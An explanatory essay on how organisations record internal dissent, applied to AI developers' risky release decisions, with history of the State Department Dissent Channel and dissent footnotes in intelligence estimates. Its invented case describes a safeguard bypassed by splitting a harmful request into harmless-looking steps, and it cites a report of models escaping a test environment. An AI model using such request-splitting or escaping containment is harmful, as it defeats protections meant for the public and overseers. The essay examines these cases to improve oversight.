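# Recording internal dissent on risky proposals inside AI developers

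## What a dissent record is and what it must do

A dissent record is a dated document showing which person or group objected to a proposal, on what grounds, and what answer they got. Government departments, hospitals and safety regulators have kept such records in various forms for decades. Recording dissent is now also an issue for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose staff sometimes believe that a model is too dangerous to train, use or release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports such fears inside two of the leading developers, based on more than two dozen sources.

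### One release decision

An invented case illustrates the parts of a dissent record. In March, a developer is about to release a model that can write and run software unattended. The model has a safeguard meant to stop it from helping anyone break into computer systems. A safety researcher finds that the safeguard fails in 9 of 40 attempts when the user splits the request into small, harmless-looking steps. Two days before the launch, she writes to the executive in charge with these figures and asks for six weeks to fix the safeguard. He replies that account monitoring will catch anyone who tries this and that a rival already sells a comparable model, and he approves the release. A year later, criminals split their requests in the same way and use the model to shut down a hospital group's computers, and several patients die.

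Her message and his reply together make a dissent record. The message includes a name, a date before the decision, a reason that someone else can check, and a request. Without the reply, the record would be incomplete, because it would show that somebody sent a warning but not that anybody considered it. The record doesn't prove that she was right, since the monitoring may have looked like a reasonable bet in March.

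The Foreign Service Journal (2023), a magazine for American diplomats, describes dissent in the State Department as deliberately offering an alternative to current or proposed policy that the dissenter expects to turn out better, not just holding a different opinion. By that standard, an employee who mentions a bad feeling over lunch has not dissented unless they also propose an alternative, such as a six-week delay.

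The same events could produce similar documents with different purposes. A whistleblower disclosure reports suspected wrongdoing or serious danger, inside or outside the organisation, often with legal protection. But the executive may have done nothing unlawful, and novel AI risks often are not clear legal violations, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers developers of the largest models. According to the National Law Review, it bars them from retaliating against employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The researcher would have to guess whether 9 failures in 40, with monitoring as a further safeguard, meet that standard.

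American agencies have long handled disagreement and wrongdoing separately. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, reserved the channel for dissent on substantive foreign policy and directed complaints about lawbreaking, fraud or waste to the inspector general. But whistleblower statutes do not always protect people who merely disagree with a policy, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a study of six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Using one route need not rule out the other. Under the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American reactor safety regulator, employees who use the process for professional disagreements keep a separate right to raise safety concerns.

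A noncompliance report is a claim that the company has broken its own policy. The researcher could have filed one if the policy had required staff to repair any safeguard that fails more than one time in ten. But in the invented case the policy let the executive decide, and he did, so she has no breach to report. A dissent record adds the most in cases like this, where an employee thinks a decision is a mistake but it didn't break policy.

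An incident report comes after the harm. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The hospital attack might well fall below that threshold. Even if it qualified, the bill's list of what to report doesn't include an employee's earlier warning, only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

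Votes and resignation letters come closer to a dissent record. If the company's safety group had split five to two, the minutes would show the division but perhaps not the reasons, and the researcher might not have a vote. A resignation letter can explain the reasons at length, but nobody has to answer it, and its author is no longer at the company to press the point. The State Department treats dissent and resignation as separate options. Staff may present dissenting views through an internal channel, and those who cannot publicly defend official policy may consider resigning.

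Organisations have mostly used four instruments to put objections on file.

- A dissent channel is a route by which staff send a disagreement about policy past their managers to senior officials who must answer it. The researcher would use it to go over the executive's head.
- A minority report is a disagreement printed in the same document as the majority's judgement. Here that might be the company's risk report, its written assessment of the model's dangers and of why it is going ahead.
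- In a red-team review, people assigned to attack a plan do so before anyone adopts it, and a named person must then give formal approval, the sign-off. A reviewer who refuses to sign files a non-concurrence, a written refusal with reasons that stays in the decision file. The NRC (2020), in its directive *NRC Non-Concurrence Process*, gives the purpose as informing management's decision, and the official who signs the document must review the objector's form first.
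- A decision log is a running, dated record of what an organisation decided, who decided it, on what evidence and against what objections.

### Who decides, and who reads the file later

Approval rules differ among AI developers, but usually an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board of directors, which can replace the chief executive, supervises. The safety group's influence depends largely on its standing with management, which can usually overrule it, move its members or dissolve it.

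Decisions other than release can also be worth objecting to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that build them before any customer sees them, and recommends a dedicated board and team to oversee that internal use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. In the invented case, the choice that mattered may have come in January, when a manager cut the time for safeguard tests from five weeks to two and nobody objected because nobody thought of it as a decision.

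The people who might read the file later want different things from it and would read it at different times. A director or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access inside the company similar to an employee's) could read it within weeks, while the company can still withdraw the model. A regulator would probably read it after the hospital attack. A court hearing a negligence claim would ask what the executive knew in March. The public would mostly learn what these readers or a journalist chose to publish.

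### Five premises

Dissent records are meant to let a later reader find out what a company knew and how it responded. This works only if somebody voices the objection, somebody writes it down, nobody alters or destroys the record, the later reader can obtain it, and that reader can tell a sound objection from a routine one. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the reader gets a usable record in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The figures are only illustrative, but they show that perfecting the archive helps little if staff stay quiet. The conditions can also conflict, since staff may hesitate to write in a file that outsiders can easily obtain.

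In the first case, the researcher sees the 9 failures but says nothing, because she is thinking of the colleagues who have worked nights for the launch and of what the launch will do for the value of her shares. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of developers' safety policies, gives two reasons to expect such silence when reviewers question employees: people are more prone to dishonesty as a group when they share a reward, and employees bound by confidentiality agreements may fear breaching them. A year later, investigators would find a spreadsheet of test results but no sign that anybody had drawn a conclusion from it.

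Or she does speak, but in a meeting where the executive answers on the spot and nobody takes minutes. After the attack, they disagree about whether she gave a warning or asked a question. The company has a motive not to keep a record, because proof that it knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence, according to the same paper. So the company's lawyers have most reason to discourage the document that would be most useful to an outsider. Some employees put their warnings in writing anyway. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives warnings about security months before the company's models escaped their test environment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

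When an objection is recorded matters as much as whether it is recorded. If the researcher's manager adds her objection to the file a week after the launch, it will look like part of the deliberation even though it wasn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues single out this failure, noting that a challenge logged after the fact shows that the company heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

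An objection can also be lost when someone else rewrites it. A project manager condensing the message for the launch file might turn "fails in 9 of 40 attempts, delay six weeks" into "some residual misuse risk, monitoring in place". The manager hasn't lied, but the failure rate and the call for a delay are gone. In a cruder, real case from 1975, a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed a memo in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had criticised American policy on Cyprus. As POGO recounts, the committee accepted an "amalgamation" of several memos instead, and Boyatt later complained that the State Department had cut up his text and mixed the pieces with other material to disguise it.

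Outsiders may be unable to obtain a record even if it is intact. The regulator may not know that the message exists. The company may argue that the message is privileged, meaning that a court cannot demand it, because the researcher copied in its lawyers. The embedded evaluator's agreement may cover test results but not internal correspondence. Even if the government has a copy, the public may not be able to see it. California exempts incident reports, and employees' reports under its whistleblower provisions, from its public records law.

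The last premise gets the least attention and may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the investigator obtains everything, and the file holds fourteen objections to the March launch. The researcher had also opposed four of the previous five releases, and no harm followed any of them. Her message stands out because it came true. If staff file fourteen objections at each of ten launches and one disaster follows, at least one of the 140 objections will probably match it, even if nobody had real foresight.

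Her objection could have stood out in March because it named a mechanism, gave a count that a colleague could reproduce, and proposed a remedy with a stated cost. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. That test is fair to the executive, because a reasonable decision that turned out badly would pass it. It is less useful for judging the objection itself, since a reader would need to know how often objections of this kind prove right. That requires keeping records of the ones that proved wrong as well.

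### Three purposes, and the problem of the name

People who call for dissent records usually want them to improve the decision, to protect the person who objects, and to show afterwards who was responsible. These aims overlap, but each requires something different from the record.

To improve a decision, an objection has to reach the decider before the decision is made. How long the record is kept hardly matters for this purpose. Under the State Department's rules for clearing proposals, when offices cannot agree, the one promoting the proposal must make the other's dissenting memorandum known to the superior who decides. Some agencies go further and investigate the disagreement until they reach a conclusion. POGO calls this a resolution mechanism, as opposed to a reporting mechanism, which only makes leaders aware of the disagreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse,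 2025), a proposal for a government-run effort to build AI at or above human level, prefers resolution because the disputes that matter most in such a project are likely to be technical. The 9 failures in 40 are a good example, because a panel could rerun the test.

A dissent record must protect the objector from retaliation now and from blame later. If a model is later used in an attack on a hospital and directors ask why the safety team let it through, a dated message stating the objection is the researcher's best defence.

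Holding people responsible requires a lasting record that identifies both the person who gave the warning and the person who overrode it. Such a record provides only what Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability, an obligation to explain. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. Pursuing this aim can undermine the first, because an executive who expects every written objection to reappear in court has reason to keep objectors out of the discussion, and staff who expect the same have reason to object to everything as a precaution.

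The conflict is greatest over whether to name the objector. The executive can weigh the warning better if he knows it comes from the person who ran the tests, and he may want to question her. Hiding her name from him would help protect her from retaliation, but she may later need to prove that she sent the warning if she is blamed. Investigators will want her as a witness but don't need to publish her identity.

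Existing designs compromise in several ways between identifying dissenters and protecting them. The State Department's 1998 rules put the author's name on the message, limited its circulation to a few senior officials, and threatened discipline for anyone who spread it further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets an objector stay anonymous by having a surrogate deal with the review panel. POGO notes that this option is unusual because resolution mechanisms normally need the dissenter to take part. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes using surrogates in AI development too. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for this kind of decision review, propose leaving challengers' names with an independent supervisor and publishing the name of whoever overrode a warning.

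None of these fits the invented case well. If only three people at the company ran the safeguard tests, the figure of 9 in 40 identifies the researcher no matter who delivers it. Her surrogate could leave the figure out, but then the executive would read only a general worry about misuse, much like the other thirteen in the file.

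## Dissent channels: the State Department's example

The best-known dissent channel belongs to the US State Department. It lets American diplomats bypass their ambassadors and send disagreements about foreign policy to the secretary of state's office, which is required to reply. The channel has operated since the early 1970s, though some presidents have encouraged its use and others have resented it.

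### Vietnam, Cambodia and a management reform

In April 1970, as the Vietnam War spread into Cambodia, some 250 State Department employees sent Secretary of State William Rogers a statement opposing the new campaign. Fifty of them were Foreign Service officers, the department's career diplomats, according to Kopp, a former diplomat who reviewed the history in 2017. Other accounts mention only 20 or 50 signers. Someone leaked the text to the press while it was still circulating for signatures. President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signers immediately, according to Berndt and Holzer in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, but the department kept them on.

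The protest was only one of the causes. *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* (Langbart, 2017) traces the channel to a management reform that the department began in January 1970. Thirteen task forces produced more than 500 recommendations, including one that officers be free to submit a dissenting statement.

The State Department's first rules on dissent, issued in February 1971, gave officers who could not agree with a report or recommendation the right to dissent without penalty, but didn't specify where to send a dissent or whether anybody had to respond. That April, diplomats in Dacca, East Pakistan (now Bangladesh), used the new right to send a telegram protesting American silence while the Pakistani army killed Bengalis. The consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed the diplomats had written it to leak it. Blood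 lost his post, and American policy stayed the same.

In November 1971 the department sent all posts a telegram setting out the first procedure and instructing that dissent remain "at least in the first instance, in-house". The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that the procedure did not oblige the department to act on the dissent it received. Rogers then assigned the job to the policy planning office, and in April 1972 the department formally created the channel. The department had planned for confidentiality from the start but added the duty to reply only after prospective users asked for it.

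William Macomber, who ran the reform, was open about wanting to contain dissent. Hannah Gurman, who has written a book on dissenting diplomats, quotes him in The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* as saying, "But we want to keep it in the house." *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) notes that the New York Times had suggested as early as November 1971 that the purpose was to curb leaks.

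### The procedure

The State Department's 1998 rules (Foreign Affairs Manual, 2 FAM 070) set out the Dissent Channel procedure in detail. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) describes the same recipients and deadlines.

Any American citizen on the staff of the State Department or the Agency for International Development (USAID) may use the Dissent Channel, but contractors, retirees and foreign nationals may not. Excluding foreign nationals leaves out a large part of the workforce, because in 2017 the department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and civil service employees and 50,400 locally employed staff, many of them foreign nationals.

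The message must concern substantive foreign policy, and its author should first have tried the ordinary channels. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house policy office, can reject a message that doesn't meet these criteria. It also advises employees in confidence before they write.

An author can send a dissent message without anyone approving its content. The rules encourage showing it to a supervisor but don't require it. An ambassador who receives a message must promptly authorise its transmission, but authorising it doesn't imply agreement. The author chooses a secrecy classification "as appropriate", under the government's normal system. The words "Dissent Channel" at the top separately restrict who receives the message, and leaving them out risks delay and a loss of confidentiality. The opening line gives the author's name and post.

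Policy Planning immediately sends copies of the message to the secretary, the deputy secretary, the under secretary for political affairs, the department's executive secretary, and the chair of the Open Forum. If the author works for another agency, its head gets a copy too. The director of Policy Planning may also send copies to other senior officials, to inform them or to get help with the reply, taking the author's wishes into account. Nobody else may see the message without the director's permission.

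The director must acknowledge the message within two working days and send a substantive reply "normally within 30-60 working days", which makes the reply deadline a target. The chair of the Open Forum has to clear the reply first. Secondary accounts give other deadlines. Gurman gives 90 days, which is close to the upper limit because 60 working days is twelve weeks, and Bird, writing in 1984, gives 30 days. Gurman also writes that the secretary must read and answer every message, but the 1998 rules only require that the secretary receive a copy, and they make the director responsible for the reply. In 1984 a group of Open Forum members had complained that neither the secretary nor the under secretary ever saw the messages.

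These intervals suit arguments over policies that last for years. The safety researcher in the invented case wrote two days before a launch, so under the State Department's timetable she could have expected an acknowledgement by launch day and an answer six to twelve weeks later. The chapter does not require officials to delay a decision while the reply is pending.

The protections for authors are broad on paper. Supervisors may not mention use of the channel unfavourably in a performance evaluation or base a poor rating on the views in a message. An author who faces retaliation can go to the inspector general or file a grievance. Officials who retaliate face discipline that can include dismissal, and so does anyone who reveals an author's name or a message's contents to unauthorised people.

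### How often diplomats have used it

The messages are hard to count because they are secret. Bird, Berndt and Holzer, and The Foreign Service Journal (2011) give totals for different periods.

| Count | Period | Messages | Messages in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | 28 |
| The Foreign Service Journal | First three decades | More than 250 | 30 |
| Berndt and Holzer | Files up to 2017 | 404 | 33 |

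All three counts are highest for 1977, the first year of Jimmy Carter's presidency. They may differ slightly for that year because they included different kinds of messages, since about 50 of the first 200 dealt with general matters such as housing allowances.

Use of the channel fell sharply afterwards. Diplomats sent 75 messages in Carter's four years, about 19 a year, and 84 in the twelve years of Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, or seven a year. Bird, writing in November 1984, found five messages in 1983 and three so far in 1984. The Journal calls the two messages of 2000 the low point of the first three decades, but its annual figures show just one in 2002 and one in 2008. From 1994 to 2010 the average was about six a year.

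Berndt and Holzer's long-run average of almost nine a year is higher, which suggests that use recovered later. Subtracting the Journal's 61 messages for 2001 to 2010 and its earlier total of more than 250 from the 404 leaves at most about 93 for 2011 to 2017, or roughly 13 a year. This estimate holds only if the two sources counted the same kinds of message.

Officials at the time disagreed about whether the totals measured how freely diplomats spoke. Alfred Atherton, then director general of the Foreign Service, told Bird that the fall under Reagan might mean the system was succeeding, because staff were getting their views into ordinary policy papers. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, attributed much of the fall to fear of retribution. Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, said he didn't know whether orthodoxy or fear explained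 it.

The record year is ambiguous too. Bird reports general agreement that Carter's administration encouraged dissent, or at least didn't stigmatise it. But as many as a dozen of that year's messages, which may be more than a third of the total, came from Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne whose embassy refused to forward his normal reports. His messages were evidence that the ordinary route was blocked. The totals also don't show how many people joined a protest, since a message with a thousand signatures counts once. Changes in the rules affect the figures as well. The department restricted the channel more tightly to foreign policy in 1998, and the official monitoring it in 2001 thought that several of that year's 11 messages broke the rules.

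### Bosnia, Syria, the travel ban and Kabul

In 1992 a dissent message protested American inaction in the Bosnian war. It leaked, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it has since been credited with helping to prompt the Dayton Accords, the 1995 peace agreement. The Research Service doesn't mention a reply. The message's influence is hard to test, because the war went on for three more years before the agreement, and because a leaked message can also have an effect through press coverage. If the message did help, the person who leaked it, against the channel's rules, may deserve more of the credit than the channel.

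In June 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for "a more militarily assertive U.S. role" in Syria's civil war. The press had a draft before the diplomats delivered the final version, and published it without their names. Secretary of State John Kerry publicly supported their right to disagree, but the administration kept its policy.

The largest message came seven months later, after President Donald Trump halted the refugee programme and barred citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries from entering the United States. About 1,000 employees signed a five-page memo against the order. They argued that barring more than 200 million legitimate travellers would not make the country safer and violated American values of non-discrimination and fair play. The New York Times, which published a version without the signatures, reported that the memo had spread "like a chain letter". The White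 House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said publicly that the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The Research Service, writing that April, saw no sign that the memo had changed the policy.

Kopp thinks such mass messages misuse the channel. He argues that it was meant for individuals working on an issue, and that a memo signed by even 50 people is sure to leak because they share the text online. Once it leaks, the audience is the public, and the number of signatures matters more than the argument. He has a point about the travel-ban memo, whose signers could hardly have expected secrecy. But a secretary of state might reasonably want to know that a thousand employees think an order is a mistake, and a single author can't convey that.

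The fourth message stayed confidential longer. In July 2021, a month before the Taliban captured Kabul, staff at the American embassy there sent a dissent message about the withdrawal and evacuation from Afghanistan. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that year that what he "read and heard" through the channel had factored into his thinking and actions. The senators could not check this without the text of the message and the reply.

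The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which was investigating the withdrawal, fought to see the message. In 2023 its chairman, Michael McCaul, announced that the committee would be able to view it. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* condemned the decision as a betrayal of the department's tradition. The 1998 rules do not provide for showing messages to Congress, and the Research Service had asked in 2017 whether wider congressional access would discourage diplomats from writing. But a committee investigating a disaster needs to know who gave a warning and when. The compromise was to let members read the message without publishing it. This gave them more than the House committee of 1975 got when it accepted a disguised version of Thomas Boyatt's memo on Cyprus.

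Three of these four messages leaked and Congress had to press for the other, so none reached outsiders through the channel's normal operation. A leak is a poor substitute for a complete dissent record, because a message leaked before delivery can't include the department's reply. Keeping messages confidential even from Congress may help diplomats write candidly to the secretary, but it also means that the channel, by design, provides little information to anyone trying to hold the department accountable.

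Leaks nevertheless continued. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, more than 100 employees signed a message calling on the department to denounce the attack. A journalist obtained the text, and it was public within five days, according to the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021).

### Messages released decades later

Obtaining the messages lawfully takes much longer. The National Security Archive, a private research institute, requested the old messages under the Freedom of Information Act. The department refused, citing an exemption for documents that precede a decision. In 2016 Congress barred agencies from using that exemption for records more than 25 years old. After a lawsuit, the Archive obtained dozens of messages, filed together with the department's replies.

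History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed* describes several dissent messages. One writer protested that the United States had taken no steps to discipline a military unit involved in the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam. Another objected to the US policy of non-intervention during mass killings of Hutus in Burundi. In 1974 an officer in Honduras complained that members of Congress were making illegal requests of the embassy, including to smuggle gemstones in the diplomatic pouch and to find them "female companionship". The department replied that its current guidance on congressional travel was "adequate". Publishing the replies matters because they show how seriously the department took its duty to answer, and in this case it answered without engaging with the complaint.

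A later message took longer to become public. In March 1994 Wayne Merry, the chief political analyst at the embassy in Moscow, wrote a 70-paragraph telegram arguing against Washington's emphasis on radical market reform in Russia. He predicted that the programme would fail economically and would "recreate an adversarial relationship between Russia and the West". Treasury officials blocked its normal distribution, saying it "would give Larry Summers a heart attack" (Summers was a senior Treasury official), so Merry sent it through the Dissent Channel. The State Department later refused to give even Merry a copy, arguing that releasing dissent messages would give future diplomats the wrong incentive. The National Security Archive's *The Long Telegram of the 1990s* (2024) announced the telegram's publication in December 2024, after another lawsuit and more than five years after the 25-year limit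 had passed.

Merry's telegram is famous partly because relations with Russia did turn hostile. Historians can now use the older files to compare it with forgotten messages, including any whose predictions failed, but those files cover only decisions made by people who left office long ago.

### Whether the messages change anything

Berndt and Holzer make the fullest case for the channel. They write that officials often bring its messages into policy discussions, change timetables or start reviews because of them, and sometimes invite the dissenters to meet the secretary. Even a message that fails at the time may influence how leaders think about the problem years later. They also consider confidentiality essential, because most dissenters want to persuade the secretary and a leak can let others use their advice against them. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee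 the channel, so both know the files. But their recent examples are still classified, so outsiders have to take the claim of influence largely on trust.

The Research Service concluded from the few public messages that the channel rarely affects policy. After dozens of interviews, Bird described more than twenty messages and found that few had made a difference. One from Panama led to warning signs for American travellers on a dangerous highway. Another, from Geneva, won a small exception to a rule against voting for new United Nations spending. A group of junior officers nearly persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to stop supporting the Khmer Rouge's seat at the United Nations, but the department's Asia specialists talked him out of it.

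However, the messages that have become public probably understate the channel's influence. Messages tend to leak when they oppose a president's settled policy, which a secretary of state can seldom overturn. Messages about minor matters, such as a request for road signs, rarely leak. The channel may therefore work best on narrow questions where the author knows more than the reader and no senior official has yet taken a public position.

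Some users valued the channel for other reasons. Boyatt said it "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate". Gurman regards this as the channel's main political function, because it gave diplomats a regulated outlet and spared administrations public opposition from their own staff. In 1984, a group of Open Forum members complained that many colleagues saw the channel as a way to relieve pressure without any real effect on policy.

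Even an accurate warning may go unanswered. An officer at a consulate in Poland used the channel to predict that the Polish government was about to impose martial law. The government did so shortly afterwards, but the department never replied to the officer. "What was the Department going to do," an officer familiar with the case asked Bird, "pat the guy on the back"?

### Retaliation against dissenters

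Boyatt lost his job as director of the Office of Cypriot Affairs within days of filing his 1974 dissent, according to Bird. The department took five months to respond, and then only acknowledged receipt. His career recovered after Kissinger left, and he later became an ambassador.

Purcell's case is better documented because a formal body investigated it. In July 1976 he told his ambassador in Australia that communists did not control the country's trade unions, which contradicted his colleagues' view. The embassy forwarded his annual labour report more than a month late, with a note disowning it, and prepared a rival report. He turned to the Dissent Channel and then received the lowest performance rating of his career. A new ambassador asked Washington to transfer him and, by Purcell's account, told him he had little chance of winning a fight with an ambassador. He retired early at the end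 of 1977.

A year later the Foreign Service Grievance Board, an independent body that hears diplomats' complaints about personnel decisions, ruled that Purcell had used the channel properly and that the embassy had "penalized" him for it. It ordered the poor ratings removed from his file. Purcell had also asked for reprimands, but the board refused them for the ambassadors because neither was a career diplomat with a personnel file to put one in. The rules failed to deter the people with the most power over him, and the board ruled in his favor after his career had ended.

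Another officer, Allen Harris, used the channel in the late 1970s because his reports on human rights in Argentina had antagonised his ambassador. He received very poor ratings and by 1984 had not been promoted since that posting. That year the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, gave him an award for his courage.

Gurman's account is more reassuring. She observes that the department moved some users of the channel away from the regions they knew, but dismissed remarkably few and promoted many to senior positions. This is compatible with Bird's cases, because an officer deciding whether to write would worry about a bad rating or a transfer well before worrying about dismissal, and may take little comfort in the prospect of vindication several years later.

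An officer early in his career writes in AFSA's *Deconstructing Dissent* that many colleagues are still afraid to use the channel, and that the union's dissent awards reportedly sometimes attract no nominees. In 2018 a news report alleged that two officials who had sidelined a civil servant they suspected of disloyalty to Trump were also in charge of the channel. National Security Archive's *Presidential Records Act Case Draws Attention to White House’s Disappearing Messaging Apps* (2018) points out that this probably gave them access to dissenters' names. The rules do not let dissenters hide their identity from the officials who run the channel, so their safety depends on who holds those posts.

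### The channel in 2025 and 2026

Diplomats still use the channel. In March 2025 a group from the department and USAID sent a message opposing the dismantling of USAID and the termination of aid programmes. They argued that the cuts would endanger American staff, worsen humanitarian crises and violate legal protections for federal employees. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) names ten authors, who received one of AFSA's awards for constructive dissent. The dismantling went ahead, but according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the message prompted congressional inquiries. Inquiries would be an unusual result for a confidential document, and they again depended on the contents reaching people outside the department.

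The State Department's current rules, *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026, revised in September), require employees to submit public statements on foreign policy for advance review but exempt views they express through the internal dissent channel.

According to the union, conditions around the channel have worsened. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports on a survey of active-duty members that received 1,061 responses in August and September. Some respondents said that dispatches from abroad must match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news goes unreported. Others said political appointees were checking up on them online, or worried that AI would capture their e-mails. The survey is weak evidence of how common these experiences are, because dissatisfied members may have been more likely to respond and AFSA is in open conflict with the administration.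 But employees who think managers are monitoring their e-mail have a reason not to submit a signed objection.

The Grievance Board, which ruled for Purcell, is also in dispute. In October 2026 AFSA accused the foreign affairs agencies of illegally appointing board members without the union's approval. A Justice Department opinion, which AFSA had criticised in August, would also mean the board's rulings were no longer final. The board could still find that an embassy had punished a dissenter, but the secretary of state or another senior official could change or reject the decision.

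## Minority reports: dissent printed beside the judgement

The State Department files dissent messages separately from the policy papers they criticise, so an official can read the policy without learning that anyone objected. A minority report is harder to miss because it is printed with the judgement. The best-known examples appear in National Intelligence Estimates, which have given the American intelligence agencies' joint view of major security questions since the 1950s. In an estimate, the agencies assess facts, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons, and leave the choice of policy to others. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the risk report.

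### How an agency gets a footnote

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the agencies produced intelligence estimates at the time. A policymaker, a member of Congress or a military commander requested an estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts serving all the agencies, drew up the questions and found someone to write a draft. Specialists at each agency commented on the draft, and the agencies' representatives then met to settle the wording. A representative who disagreed with a passage could try to persuade the others, and if that failed, the agency could write a dissenting footnote. The council usually showed the text to other experts, including some from outside the agencies, before the heads of the agencies approved it, typically on the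 day they received it.

Sherman Kent, who ran the council's predecessor from 1952 to 1967, explained that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. The agency heads could try to persuade the director but could not outvote him, so those who still disagreed put their views in footnotes to his text. Since a reform in 2004, a separate director of national intelligence has overseen the council. A safety group that advises a chief executive is in much the same position as those agency heads were.

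The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires the council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", which means the individual agencies. An older wording, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, required such views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so the council could decide whether to include dissents from its own drafts.

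*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as Directive 203, covers all the agencies' analysis, including short memoranda. It requires analysts to consider significant differences between agencies fully and bring them to the attention of the policymakers who use the analysis. Analysts should also state their judgements clearly and not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. The directive also sets numerical ranges for words that express likelihood, so "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent.

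The standards date from 2007. National Intelligence University (2024) traces them to a law Congress passed in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq. The director reapproved them in June 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*. Neither the law nor the directive specifies where in a document a dissent must appear or requires the majority to answer it.

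The dissenter is normally an agency, and the text gives at most the title of the agency's head. In the Dissent Channel, by contrast, the author's name opens the message, and the Federal Reserve names the officials who vote against an interest-rate decision. An intelligence red team also differs, because its members are assigned to argue against a judgement.

Dissenting through an agency shields individual analysts, but an analyst who disagrees with her own agency gets no footnote. Directive 203 lets her complain about bias or political pressure, first inside her agency and then to an analytic ombuds, who handles complaints in confidence, so readers of the estimate would not learn of hers. In the invented case, the safety researcher's objection would appear in the risk report only if her team adopted it. If the head of the team sided with the executive, the report would show no disagreement.

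### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war against Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate on the country's weapons programmes. The agencies had never produced one. The council finished it in about three weeks, though estimates typically take three to six months. The agencies received a draft on 23 September, their analysts met for one day on 25 September, and the agency heads approved the text on 1 October. The council skipped the outside review. Its vice chairman later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus".

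The intelligence estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) opens with a summary called the key judgements. Three agencies disputed parts of the document.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) rejected most agencies' main nuclear judgement, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. INR agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but said the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

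Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, where the government's nuclear experts worked, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes probably had another purpose. INR accepted the department's technical findings and argued that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and their unusual lack of secrecy in buying them. INR also disputed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, calling them "highly dubious".

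Most agencies thought Iraq probably intended its new drone to deliver biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed and thought the drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although it could carry such weapons.

Printing the reasons gave readers information that a vote count would have left out. The Energy Department rejected the evidence that INR considered central to the case for a nuclear programme but still believed the programme existed, and an attentive policymaker could have asked the department why.

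The phrase "most agencies" was less helpful. The Senate committee found that the majority on the tubes consisted of four agencies. Two of these, the National Security Agency and the agency for satellite imagery, mainly collected intelligence and did not analyse material from every kind of source. The four agencies that did such analysis had split evenly over the tubes, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Energy Department and INR on the other. They had split three to one on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all.

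Some dissents were easier to find than others. The Energy Department's was one sentence in brackets, directly after the claim it disputed. The Air Force's appeared with the judgements on drones. INR's view of the nuclear programme filled two paragraphs at the end of the key judgements, and a note in the opening paragraph directed readers to it. But INR's doubts about African uranium were in an annex on page 84, sixty pages after the statement that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore. An INR analyst told the committee that many readers never get past the key judgements. Even those who read on could easily have seen the uranium claim and missed the objection.

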